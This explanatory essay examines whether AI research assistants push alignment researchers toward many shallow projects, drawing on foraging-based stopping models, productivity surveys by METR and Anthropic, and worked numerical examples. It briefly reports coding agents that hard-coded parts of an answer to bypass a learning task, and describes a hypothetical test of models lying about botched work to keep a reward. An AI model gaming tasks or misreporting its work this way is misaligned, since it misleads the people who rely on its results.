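# Whether AI research assistants push alignment researchers toward breadth over depth

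## What breadth and depth mean in alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and how to tell whether they do. Much of it is empirical, such as running a set of tests on a new model or training a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into patterns a person can try to interpret. Some of it is theoretical, such as proving that a debate protocol, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, has a useful property. Some is conceptual, such as defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough that a test for it would measure the right thing. The term refers roughly to the idea that a model could behave well in training while holding other aims. These examples come from *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026), a forecast of which parts of the field AI will take over.

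Nearly all of this work is indirect. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that researchers study proxies because they cannot put an advanced AI system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. They test a model's honesty, read signals from its internals, or build "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. For each result, they then need to argue how much the proxy reveals about the system they care about.

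Researchers now use AI research assistants to search the literature, write code, run experiments, analyse data and draft papers. These systems make a project much easier to start, and one worry is that alignment researchers will respond by taking on more projects and finishing each less thoroughly. *The unintended consequences of large language models* (Duede, Gross and colleagues, 2026) predicts that the technology will push scientists in general "to do more, less well".

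### Whose breadth?

A researcher can be broad by running many projects, perhaps all on one subject, or by moving between subjects, even with only one project open at a time. A field can be broad even if each of its members studies only one subject, because together they study many.

In a hypothetical group of four alignment researchers, each ran one project last year, each on a different subject: debate, sparse autoencoders, tests for deception, and the theory of how to build systems that accept correction. This year they all have AI assistants, and each researcher runs two projects on deception tests and one on sparse autoencoders, because those subjects come with open code and ready-made models and the assistants are fastest there. The group's output has tripled to twelve projects. Each researcher now studies two subjects instead of one, but the group as a whole studies two, down from four.

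Part of this pattern has already turned up in the natural sciences. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Hao and colleagues found that scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics under study shrank by nearly 5%. (A count of papers does not reveal how many subjects each scientist covers, so the middle quantity in the invented example stays open.)

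Different measures of breadth can give different results even within a single study. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, examined 47,959 articles from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, the topics of individual papers drew slightly closer together, while the sources they cited stayed as varied as before or became a little more so. The study also measures depth, which it defines as how much an author has already published in the subfield. This captures the author's expertise, but the concern here is hasty work, which a specialist with twenty years' experience can still publish.

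### Depth as thoroughness

Duede and colleagues give a definition that fits the worry better. They define a project's depth as the share of its maximum scientific value that the researcher obtains before moving on. Nobody can measure this share in a real project because the maximum is unknown, but the definition is useful for classifying cases.

A research project can be divided into discovery, the work required for publication, and discretionary development. In the discovery phase, the researcher forms a hypothesis, runs a first experiment and looks at preliminary data to learn whether the project is worth developing. If it is, the researcher must then make figures, format and proofread the paper, and submit it. Anything beyond that is discretionary development, such as follow-up experiments or a sensitivity analysis, which checks whether the result holds under different assumptions. The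 paper may be publishable without any discretionary development.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a researcher wants to know whether language models lie about their own mistakes. She writes 50 prompts in which a model has botched a task and will lose a reward if it admits this, and runs them on one model. In 18 cases the model gives a false account of what it did. With an AI assistant the work takes two days, and her headline result is that the model deceives its users 36% of the time.

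This could be wrong for several reasons. The model may be unusual. Fifty prompts is a small sample, and even if they were randomly drawn from such situations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 50%. She may have reworded the prompts until she got a result. Or the model may have lost track of what it did, which would make its false account an error rather than a lie.

In the thorough version, she tests six models from three developers. She runs every prompt with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance element in a model's answers, to see how much the result depends on luck. A colleague writes a second, held-out set of prompts, which she doesn't open until she has settled her own prompts and scoring rules. Finally, she removes the reward and asks the same question about the same botched task, so that the model has no incentive to lie. If it still gives a false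 account in 15 cases out of 50, the incentive explains perhaps three of the original 18. Of these checks, this is the one that changes the conclusion, and it might take an afternoon.

How long a project takes is a poor guide to its depth. Work is shallow when the researcher stops with much of the project's value unrealised and presents the result as finished. A researcher who spends six months building a benchmark and stops after running one model on it once has done shallow work. Finding a scoring bug in a published benchmark and working out which results change is a thorough project, even if it takes only an afternoon.

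A pilot study is deliberately small. The researcher runs it to decide whether a larger study is worth doing, and doesn't draw firm conclusions from it. Nee and colleagues ran a pilot to measure how varied the cited sources were. They first sampled 10 papers per field and year, then expanded to 35, and they fixed the design of the expansion before collecting the additional data. The two-day deception experiment would make a good pilot, but it becomes shallow work if its author publishes the 36% figure and turns to something else. If she instead looks at the 18 cases, finds them unconvincing and drops the idea, she has ended a project in its discovery phase, which isn't shallow work.

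### What AI assistants do in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposed list of the tasks that make up AI research, divides the work into six stages: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. A thorough project goes through the middle stages more than once, first to get a result and then to try to refute it.

People still make most of the decisions. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the company's coding agents produced in August 2026, and staff set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. Assistants do make suggestions. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Scientists exploring research directions often asked it to propose what to investigate, while those developing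 a specific question usually brought their own and asked ChatGPT to refine or criticise it.

Design depends on reading, which is also the most common scientific use of general chatbots. It accounted for more than 35% of scientific requests to ChatGPT in June and July 2026, according to *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026). Researchers who took part in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) found the tools particularly valuable when first exploring an unfamiliar field, which makes it easier to change subject. They may not then know the new subject well. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) cautions that "coverage is not comprehension", although an AI tool can read and synthesise 100 to 200 papers in under ten minutes and a person needs two to three weeks.

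The way researchers build and run experiments has changed a great deal. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, though the available computing power had grown too. Agents' success at this work varies by task. OpenAI's November estimates, reported by EconoTimes in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), were 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves a finished model. In October, agents working without human help finished 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

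For the last two stages, *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* reports that data analysis and modelling made up 42% of a sample of scientists' use of Google's Gemini, and that writing and communication made up more than 30% of scientific requests to ChatGPT. None of these figures separates out alignment researchers, though their empirical work relies on much the same kinds of code and models.

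An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and scores alignment experiments itself, within a setup that people chose. It differs from an assistant in degree. Epoch AI rates tasks from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works end to end with little or no human involvement. At 2, a person leads the work and AI speeds up parts of it. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a high-level request, and a person corrects and approves the result. Assistants work roughly between 2 and 4. Because the scale rates tasks, the same system can be rated 4 for running an evaluation and 1 for choosing a research agenda. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had a "research intern" able to do well-defined tasks under human direction. Its next goal, for March 2028, is a system that could set its own research questions, as Fortune (2026) describes it.

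The difference between an AI assistant and an automated researcher matters for depth because it affects who decides when a project is finished. A person working with an assistant makes that decision, and their deadlines and ambitions explain it. An automated researcher makes much of the decision itself, so the explanation has to come from its training and instructions.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

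Whether AI can deepen a project depends on the kind of tasks that deepening it requires. Bowkis and colleagues, following the alignment researcher Jan Leike, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether someone has done them well. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. For example, anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they cannot specify how. The troublesome fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and Bowkis and colleagues include drawing conclusions about alignment from a proxy among them.

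In the deception study, adding five models and ten seeds is a crisp task, because it is easy to check whether the script ran, and an assistant can do it overnight. Thinking of the version without a reward, and judging whether it really separates lying from confusion, is fuzzy. An assistant could therefore make a paper look deeper, with more models, more seeds and a longer appendix, without anyone giving more thought to what the result means. Even tasks that look crisp involve judgement. When an agent searches a model for bad behaviour, the agent or the researcher has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous transcript.

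### The claim, link by link

The worry about AI assistants is really a chain of claims:

1. The tools lower the cost of some parts of a research project.
2. Researchers respond by starting more projects.
3. Each project gets less development than it would have had.
4. The field's knowledge suffers.

Any of these links can hold even if the next one fails. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) argues that when literature surveys and re-implementations of earlier methods take days instead of weeks, researchers can pursue more ideas and abandon dead ends sooner. The scientists whom Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed for *AI in Science* reported saving nearly seven hours a week and putting most of it back into research, which could mean a new project or more time on an old one. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, which looks more like an excess of new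 ideas than further work on old ones. Duede and colleagues' model predicts that researchers will develop a project less when AI speeds up its early or obligatory parts, and more when AI speeds up the discretionary part.

The claim that thin projects lead to poorer knowledge is the weakest step in the argument, because breadth is sometimes the right choice. Suppose a researcher has twenty weeks and ten possible directions, exactly one of which would produce useful results, and can't tell in advance which one. Spending ten weeks on each of two directions gives a 20% chance of working on the good one. The researcher could instead run a one-week pilot on all ten, then spend the remaining ten weeks on the best. This finds the good direction every time if a week is enough to recognise it, and half the time if pilots miss it half the time.

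Alignment research resembles this case in places. Africa notes that the team had explicitly not yet found the right crisp questions for three of its five research agendas, and Bowkis and colleagues treat judging whether a body of research is broad enough as part of steering it. But the arithmetic assumes that a pilot gives real information about its direction, and that somebody spends the remaining ten weeks on the direction that survives. The first assumption may not hold. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents proposed directions that impressed expert reviewers, then quickly rejected them based on poor or synthetic data.

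## Why faster tools can lead to more projects, each less developed

Suppose an AI assistant saves a researcher ten hours a week. *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (2025) describes two extremes for using the saved time. Researchers could complete more projects with the same effort on each, or they could keep the same number of projects and spend the hours on stronger analysis and more ambitious questions. The model of Duede and colleagues explains why researchers may go beyond the first extreme and put less effort into each project than before.

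### The rule for stopping

The model comes from the study of how animals feed. A bird eating berries finds them quickly at first and more slowly as the bush empties, and it eats nothing while it flies to the next bush. In 1976 the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when it should leave. It eats the most over a day if it leaves as soon as its rate of finding berries has dropped to the average for the whole habitat, including flight time. If the bushes are closer together, that average is higher, so the bird should leave each bush sooner, with more berries still on it.

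Duede and colleagues put a researcher in the place of the bird. The flight becomes the search for a project worth doing, and the berries become the value she gets out of it. They use these quantities:

- s is the length of the discovery phase. At the end of it she learns v, the most that the project could be worth.
- a is the time that the required work takes, and b is the time she spends on discretionary development. Together they make up the development time, t = a + b.
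- u(t) is thoroughness, the share of v obtained after development time t. It stays at zero until she has finished the required work, then climbs towards 1, with each extra week adding less than the week before.
- λ (lambda) is her long-run rate of return, meaning the total value of her projects divided by all the time she has spent, including time on ideas she abandoned.

λ is also the opportunity cost of her time, because a week on this project is a week she can't spend on her research in general. She does best by stopping when

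v·u′(t) = λ

where u′(t) is the speed at which thoroughness is still growing. The left side is what one more week on this project would add, and the right side is what an average week of her research yields. A project with a larger v gets more development, since each extra percentage point of it is worth more. If a project's v is low enough, even the best stopping point doesn't repay the time, and she drops it at the end of the discovery phase. Duede and colleagues call the threshold v₀. The rule is the same whether she finishes one project before starting the next or keeps several going at once.

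The value of λ depends on how quickly the researcher gets through every stage, so a tool that speeds up one stage changes her decisions about all of them. A faster literature search can lead her to spend less time on robustness checks, even on a project whose literature she has already read.

### Three places to save time

Duede and colleagues prove their results without numbers, but a hypothetical researcher can illustrate them. Half of her ideas turn out to be worth 1 unit and half 0.5. She needs three months to find out which kind an idea is and another month to do the required work. Each month of discretionary development captures about 63% of the remaining value. Her best policy is to publish both kinds, developing the good ideas to 89% of their value and the weak ones to 78%.

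Now suppose an assistant cuts her discovery phase to one month. She can find a replacement for any idea faster, so λ goes up. She drops the weak ideas, which are no longer worth the time to develop, and develops the good ones to 83% instead of 89%. The first result is that when discovery gets faster, researchers become choosier about what they publish and develop each published project less. The average thoroughness of her papers only falls from 84% to 83%, because she no longer publishes the less thorough papers on weak ideas, so someone who looked only at averages across her published work could miss the change.

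Next, the assistant takes over figures, formatting and submission, cutting the required work from a month to a week. Her time becomes more valuable again, which is a reason to drop more projects, but a publishable paper also takes less time to produce, which is a reason to keep more. Duede and colleagues prove that the second effect is always larger. The saving comes once per published paper, so its effect on the value of her time is spread over all the time between one completed paper and the next, including discovery and dead ends. A borderline project takes up only part of that time but gets the full saving. In the example, she goes back to publishing the weak ideas, now at 56% of their value, and the good ones fall to 78%. So less required work makes researchers both less choosy and less thorough.

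The third result, by contrast, is that a researcher develops her projects more thoroughly if the assistant speeds up discretionary development itself. λ still rises, but by less than the speed of development. If discretionary development takes up 40% of her working time, making it 10% faster raises the value of her time by only about 4%, so she gives up less by developing a project further. Whether she also becomes choosier depends on the shape of u. Duede and colleagues show that she becomes less choosy if the percentage gain from each 1% of extra development shrinks as a project matures, as it does with the curve in this example.

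### How large the effects are

A simpler case, again not from the paper, shows the sizes more clearly. Let all projects have the same value, and let thoroughness be u = 1 − e^(−kb), where k sets how fast discretionary development pays off. The researcher picks b to get the most value per month, which is v·u divided by the length of a whole project, s + a + b. Setting the derivative to zero and writing y for kb gives

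e^y − y − 1 = k(s + a)

The project's value has dropped out. The table counts a fully developed project as one unit of value.

| What speeds up | s + a (months) | k | Discretionary development per project (months) | Thoroughness | Projects a year | Value a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 83% | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| Discovery and required work, threefold | 1 | 1 | 1.15 | 68% | 5.6 | 3.8 |
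| Discretionary development, threefold | 3 | 3 | 0.84 | 92% | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Everything, threefold | 1 | 3 | 0.58 | 83% | 7.6 | 6.3 |

It may be surprising that tripling the speed of everything, as in the last row, leaves thoroughness unchanged. In this example thoroughness depends only on the product k(s + a), and tripling every speed triples k while cutting s + a to a third. A tool's effect on thoroughness therefore depends on which stage it speeds up most. A tool that made the early and obligatory work three times faster and discretionary development only twice as fast would still lower thoroughness, to 78%.

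Total value rises in every row because each improvement raises λ, which is value per unit of time. The researcher who drops from 83% to 68% produces over 80% more value a year than before. In this model, a sensible researcher trying to get the most out of her time would choose shallower projects, and any harm to science has to come from something the model leaves out.

The incentive to do shallower work is also weaker than the drop from 83% to 68% suggests. If the researcher in the second row kept to her old standard of 83%, she would finish about 4.4 projects a year and produce 3.6 units of value instead of 3.8, a loss of around 5%. A strict supervisor or a dislike of leaving things unfinished could easily outweigh that loss.

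Laboratory studies of foraging give some reason to expect this stickiness. Participants in *Dopamine Modulates Dynamic Decision-Making during Foraging* adjusted to richer and poorer surroundings in the direction that Charnov's rule predicts, but every one of them stayed too long, by 8 seconds on average. Rats in *Reward maximization assessed using a sequential patch depletion task* moved on sooner when the delay between feeding sites was short, which corresponds to new projects being easy to find, but they still stayed longer than was optimal. These studies are at most a hint, because a researcher deciding whether to run another control experiment has months to think and colleagues to compare herself with.

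### A first answer almost for free

In February 2026, the machine learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos described how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had shortened the discovery phase of his research (quoted in Willison, 2026). He used to explore a new idea by putting together something clumsy or asking a student for a short run, and went deeper if the run showed a signal. Claude Code now does that first step with a few days of computing time, and he gets the answer "basically for free, in terms of human effort". Karel D'Oosterlinck of OpenAI described using the company's agent, Codex, to set up one-off experiments in unfamiliar code (quoted in another post, Willison, 2026). Codex reads the relevant internal discussions, collects useful changes from other people's experimental code, writes up notes and puts the experiment together.

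*A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* predicts wider exploration, which is compatible with Duede and colleagues' first result. The researcher they describe looks at more ideas than before and leaves each one sooner.

A challenge that Papailiopoulos runs shows how much a first answer can leave undeveloped. Papailiopoulos began by asking two coding agents for the smallest transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) that they could train to add ten-digit numbers with at least 99% accuracy. One agent produced a network with 6,080 adjustable parameters and the other produced one with 1,644. Both passed the test. Other people, many of them using AI agents of their own, then got a trained network down to 62 parameters. A researcher who had published the 1,644-parameter network and moved on would have reported one more than 26 times as large as the best one found later. But Papailiopoulos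 didn't have to do the rest of the work personally, because a public leaderboard attracted people who wanted to do it. Duede and colleagues model one researcher at a time, so their model doesn't cover this way of reaching depth. It probably works best where anyone can check an entry by running a script.

A second project illustrates λ better. Papailiopoulos had asked a student to test whether a transformer could learn from examples to work as a small general-purpose computer, but the attempt failed. In *Can You Train a Computer?*, Papailiopoulos recalls that the group spent no more than a couple of weeks on it because "there were greener pastures", which is an opportunity cost. Coding agents later made it practical to try again. The remaining work was mostly tedious iteration, more than anyone could justify on a side project, and agents made it easy. The resulting network ran about 800 test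 cases of programs it had never seen, such as multiplication and square roots, and got over 99.5% right. Here faster development revived a project the group had dropped, as expected from the third result.

### When the tools make mistakes

Duede and colleagues deliberately assume that the tools save time without adding errors, to show that the pull towards shallower projects would remain even if AI worked as well as its keenest supporters imagine. The agents in the computer project did not work that well. After ordinary training failed, Codex hard-coded parts of the answer into the surrounding program, so the network no longer had to learn them. Claude Code's first substitute did part of the computation in ordinary program code. Both agents reported this when Papailiopoulos asked. The version that finally worked took 22 steering messages, one of which suggested a different way of representing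 numbers that may have mattered more than anything else.

The model assumes that the discovery phase reveals what a project is worth, but a first answer obtained by a shortcut doesn't reveal this. A careful researcher will check the answer, so her discovery phase shrinks by less than the agent's speed suggests, and she is under less pressure to move on than that speed would imply. A researcher who doesn't check saves the full amount of time but chooses her projects on bad information, so she develops some that are worthless and drops some that were good. These errors add to the problem the model already predicts, which is that each project is less developed.

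### When readers are short of time

In Duede and colleagues' model, a paper places no burden on its readers. Kuhle (2026) drops that assumption in *AI-Augmented Research*. In Kuhle's model, authors differ in reputation, which is the probability that one of their papers is correct, and readers have a fixed amount of attention for checking papers. Readers can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it without checking.

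Suppose a reader gains 1 point from using a correct result and loses 2 from using a wrong one. If checking a paper takes attention worth 0.3 points, readers do best to ignore papers by authors who are right less than 30% of the time, check papers by those who are right between 30% and 85% of the time, and trust the rest. As writing takes less effort, more papers compete for the same attention, so the attention needed to check each one is effectively worth more. If it is worth 0.6 points, readers check only papers by authors who are right between 60% and 70% of the time. When writing takes no effort, the share of papers that anyone checks falls to zero, and readers believe a paper if its author has a reputation for being right more than two-thirds of the time.

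This matters for depth because a robustness check benefits a researcher mostly when somebody looks at it. Adding one does little for an unknown researcher whose paper nobody opens, or for a famous one whom everybody believes anyway. In Kuhle's model, authors choose only how many papers to write, so the effect on robustness checks is an inference from it. This inference suggests that easier writing could lower thoroughness in a second way, and that the rising totals in the table are too optimistic because they leave out the time readers spend. If AI reduces the work of checking proportionally more than the work of writing, the process reverses, and readers check more authors, including obscure ones.

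### When institutions respond

Duede and colleagues hold journals, employers and funders fixed because researchers change their habits faster than institutions change their policies. That assumption won't hold over a few years, and their model can be used to estimate roughly how much a policy could change. Suppose the researcher whose discovery and required work became three times faster can publish no more papers than she did before, about 2.5 a year. She can no longer spend the time she saves on starting the next project, so she has 3.75 months for discretionary development on each paper and reaches 98% thoroughness, up from 68%. However, she produces about a third less total value than she would have without the limit.

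### When a result is worth little until it is finished

The model's result depends most on the assumption of diminishing returns. In the model, u rises fastest just after the required work is done and more slowly from then on, so a researcher loses little by stopping early.

Some research yields little value until it is nearly complete. Most of a proof that a debate protocol has some property may be worth very little if the missing step is the hard one. Suppose a project yields nothing until two months of discretionary development are complete and then yields everything. With three months of discovery and required work, the researcher completes 2.4 projects a year. If faster tools cut those three months to one, she completes four a year, each as fully developed as before. Much the same happens when the jump in value is less abrupt. If value builds slowly, then steeply, then levels off, the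 best stopping point always lies beyond the steep part.

Empirical alignment work probably has both diminishing returns and sudden jumps in value. In the study of whether models lie about their mistakes, testing more models and random seeds adds less each time, but running the version without a reward can overturn the conclusion. That check could come at any point in the project. The researcher in the theoretical model knows the whole curve in advance and would wait for a late jump. A real researcher sees only that her last three checks added less and less, so she may stop, even if the check that matters would take only one more afternoon. She is also more likely to stop early if her employer gives her credit for the unfinished study, whatever it is worth to the field.

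### Novelty and scope

Two other models are about different choices. *A Quest for AI Knowledge* (Gans, 2025), a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, models how AI affects the choice between novel and incremental projects. In the model, questions are points on a line, like doses of a drug. Once scientists know the effect at two doses, a doctor can use AI to predict perfectly the effect at every dose in between, as long as the two are no further apart than the AI's range. AI can't predict effects above the highest dose tested, and a scientist decides how far past that dose to experiment next.

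Without AI, a discovery at distance d is worth d − d²/(6q), where q is the largest uncertainty at which people will still act on what they know. If q is 10 and research costs almost nothing, the best distance is 30, where the discovery is worth 15. An AI with a range of 10 changes nothing, because a step of 10 that it could fill in is worth only 10. An AI with a range of 20 makes a step of 20 worth 20, so the scientist shortens her step from 30 to 20, or "works to the AI" in Gans's phrase. If the AI has a range of 40, she takes a step of 40. Moderately capable AI therefore makes research less novel and very capable AI makes it more novel, although the drop in novelty disappears if research is expensive enough.

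Gans counts even the drop from 30 to 20 as a gain in efficiency, much as the researcher described by Duede and colleagues benefits from leaving projects early. But the AI in Gans's model helps the people who use research and does not save the scientist time, so the model does not cover how many projects she runs. The assumption that AI can only fill gaps also fit the systems of early 2025 better than today's.

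*AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) offers a more direct alternative to Duede and colleagues' model. In it, a research team chooses the scope of a study, meaning how many datasets, alternative specifications and edge cases to cover. The team widens the study when AI speeds up routine work, but keeps the scope the same when AI speeds up writing that happens after the results are settled. Duede and colleagues' model would predict thinner work in the second case. The models disagree because opportunity cost in Fourie's doesn't grow with the scope of the study, so saving time on one paper doesn't give the team a reason to move on to the next one sooner.

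Fourie's evidence comes from 24 series of economics working papers. Papers that disclosed AI use were about a tenth longer than the same economist's other papers, mostly because of longer appendices, and they credited more research assistants. Papers that disclosed AI only for writing showed no consistent difference. These results fit the case in which AI speeds up discretionary development. So does the experience of the researcher haewonc, who found in *My week using Claude Code* that the analysis became more rigorous when writing the code for it took almost no effort.

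Pages are a rough measure of depth, and economists may use AI, or mention using it, mainly on their bigger projects. A more serious problem with using Fourie's comparison to test Duede and colleagues' claim is that a higher λ lowers thoroughness on everything a researcher does, including the papers she writes without AI. Comparing her AI papers with her other papers cancels out that effect, so her AI papers could be longer even if all her work had become less thorough than before.

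## How AI tools have changed what technical researchers work on

AI can change which tasks a researcher does as well as how fast she does them. Once an assistant can build a website or a data viewer in an hour, people start building them. This is task substitution, a shift of working time toward tasks that AI has sped up. It makes AI's benefit harder to estimate, because doing a task ten times faster helps little if the task has little value.

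### Three measures of the same week

In May 2026 METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI systems can do and how they affect productivity, published a note on three meanings of "uplift", the factor by which AI improves someone's work. Uplift on old tasks is how many times faster a person could now do the tasks that filled her week before AI. Uplift on new tasks is how many times longer her current week's tasks would take without AI. Uplift in value is how many times more valuable her work has become.

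The formulas come from Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*. Let a task take t₀ hours without AI and t₁ hours with it, and let x₀ and x₁ be the number of times a person does it per week before and after she gets AI. Summing over all tasks,

uplift on old tasks = Σ t₀x₀ / Σ t₁x₀

uplift on new tasks = Σ t₀x₁ / Σ t₁x₁

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. A core experiment is worth 10 units to her, and AI cuts the time it takes from 10 hours to 8. An interactive dashboard for her data is worth 2 units, and AI cuts the time from 10 hours to 1. She can use only eight dashboards a week.

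Before AI, an hour spent on experiments yields 1 unit of value and an hour spent on dashboards yields 0.2, so the researcher runs four experiments and builds no dashboards. With AI, an hour yields 1.25 units on experiments and 2 on dashboards. She builds all eight dashboards in eight hours and runs four experiments in the other 32. Her week is now worth 56 units, up from 40.

| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
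|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 40 hours ÷ 32 hours | 1.25 |
| Value | 56 units ÷ 40 units | 1.4 |
| New tasks | 120 hours ÷ 40 hours | 3 |

The researcher's value uplift falls between 1.25 and 3 because she chooses the mix of work she values most. With AI, her old week of four experiments takes 32 hours, so in 40 hours she could do 1.25 times as much of the same work. She picks a different mix only if it is worth more, so her uplift is at least 1.25. Without AI, the new week's tasks would take 120 hours, so she could have done a third of them in 40 hours. She preferred the four experiments, so the old week was worth at least a third of the new one, and her uplift is at most 3.

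Cunningham and Whitfill's proof assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. That assumption fails here because only eight dashboards are useful, but neither comparison involves more than eight. The proof also assumes that the researcher knows what her tasks are worth. If each dashboard is really worth only half a unit and she builds eight anyway, her week is worth 44 units. Her value uplift is then 1.1, lower than if she had only run experiments, while her uplift on new tasks is still 3.

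METR calls such dashboards "Cadillac tasks", meaning tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick, and that add much less value than the time savings suggest. If a dashboard had taken 1,000 hours by hand, uplift on new tasks would be 201, but the week would still be only 1.4 times as valuable as before. As an example, Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them started building personal apps once Claude could produce a working one in a single attempt. It felt like a huge gain because months of work had shrunk to minutes. But he had built almost no apps before, which suggests that they had never been worth much to him relative to the effort.

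That inference is weaker for tasks that used to take a very long time, because people might have left a year-long task undone even though it was valuable.

A quick task can add breadth or depth, depending on its purpose. If a researcher builds a dashboard to read through a model's answers, she may discover that her scoring rule is wrong, and the dashboard then makes the experiment more thorough. A dashboard for an unrelated side project makes her work broader. None of the three measures captures this difference, because a robustness check that she would once have skipped counts as a new task, just as a new project does.

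### Three times as fast, less than three times as valuable

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers about how AI affected the speed and value of their work. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked three questions about value, including how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and how many copies of the respondent without AI the team would need to hire as a replacement. The median answers to these questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

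Task substitution would produce a gap between how much AI speeds up work and how much value it adds. METR describes an academic who spends a tenth of the week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI doesn't speed up any other work that week, the overall speed-up is 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9, although the website may contribute very little to the research. METR had expected many such cases and was surprised that the gap wasn't larger.

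The figures may be too high. METR used a convenience sample, drawn largely from GitHub, academic directories, X and its staff's contacts, and only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Those who did may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value in two or more answers. It could find public output from only two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

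METR's own staff reported the lowest value gains of any group. They knew of an earlier METR trial in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. Those developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. Knowing this may have made the staff's estimates more realistic, which is the explanation METR weakly favours, or too cautious. The staff may also do different work from other respondents, or be less free to switch to the tasks where AI helps most.

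Even an accurate answer about value would be weak evidence of thoroughness, because METR defined value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". An extra robustness check counts only if one of those people would value it.

When METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, task substitution interfered with the experiment. METR paid 57 developers to list tasks from their own projects, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they left some tasks off the list because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

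Some developers told METR that they now attempted different types of tasks that suited AI agents. Others said that when they had AI, the quality of their code differed, or they chose to write a different amount of tests and documentation. METR doesn't report whether quality and the amount of tests and documentation went up or down, so these differences could be evidence of either more or less thorough work.

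The trial could measure speed only on tasks that developers were still willing to risk doing without AI. Developers from the original trial finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in 4% less, though both results are compatible with no effect. METR thinks these estimates are probably too low, because developers left out the tasks where they expected AI to help most.

*To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers about what AI let them do that they could not do before. The most common theme was doing familiar work faster (45%). Other themes included doing work that had previously been beyond their reach (36.9%) and doing new kinds of work, mostly building for AI agents and directing them (12.4%). These two themes are changes in what people do, but the finding about faster work doesn't show what developers did with the time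 they saved.

### New work at Anthropic

The most detailed account of such changes is *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), which comes from a company that makes the tools. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them and analysed 200,000 transcripts of staff using Claude Code.

Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, the questionnaire behind the study, estimated that on average they used Claude in 59% of their work and that 27% of that work would not have happened otherwise. Together, these figures suggest that roughly a sixth of everything they did was new. Both figures are imprecise because people answered each question by choosing a band 20 percentage points wide.

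Staff said the new work included documentation and testing, which make a project more thorough but are often skipped when people are short of time. It also included scaling up projects, building interactive dashboards, and doing exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. Exploratory work belongs to the discovery phase of a project. Without a breakdown of the 27% figure, we can't tell whether breadth or depth gained more.

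The interviews contain some evidence of greater depth. One person said that Claude helped them "persist on tasks that I previously would've given up on immediately". Another did more thorough testing. For the team that handles the first stage of training Claude, over half of Claude Code use was for building new features, and much of this involved running extra experiments. One researcher had many copies of Claude test different approaches to a problem at once, which made that project deeper, though the researcher enjoyed it as "extra breadth to explore".

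Staff reported spending somewhat less time and producing much more in nearly every category of task. Anthropic could not determine where the saved time went. Some people spent much longer on tasks when they used Claude, often because they had to clean up its code or work out what it had done. They later lost some of the time they had saved at the start of a project.

Staff were also working outside their specialities. A back-end engineer built a complex user interface that surprised the company's designers. Others said they could now handle databases or front-end code they would have been afraid to touch before.

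Several engineers worried about losing deeper skills as they relied on Claude. Someone who debugs a hard problem by hand reads a lot of irrelevant documentation and code, and learns how the system works along the way. Claude goes straight to the problem, so the person learns less. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision," in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude, but relying on Claude may erode those skills. Some engineers kept in practice by occasionally solving a problem without it. Others were unconcerned, and one accepted losing skills they no longer needed.

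These are self-reports from employees of Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their answers weren't anonymous. The company recruited about half of them through open posts on internal channels, which probably attracted people with strong opinions. The models have also improved greatly since August 2025, which could have increased the amount of new work and the temptation to delegate.

### Eight times as much code

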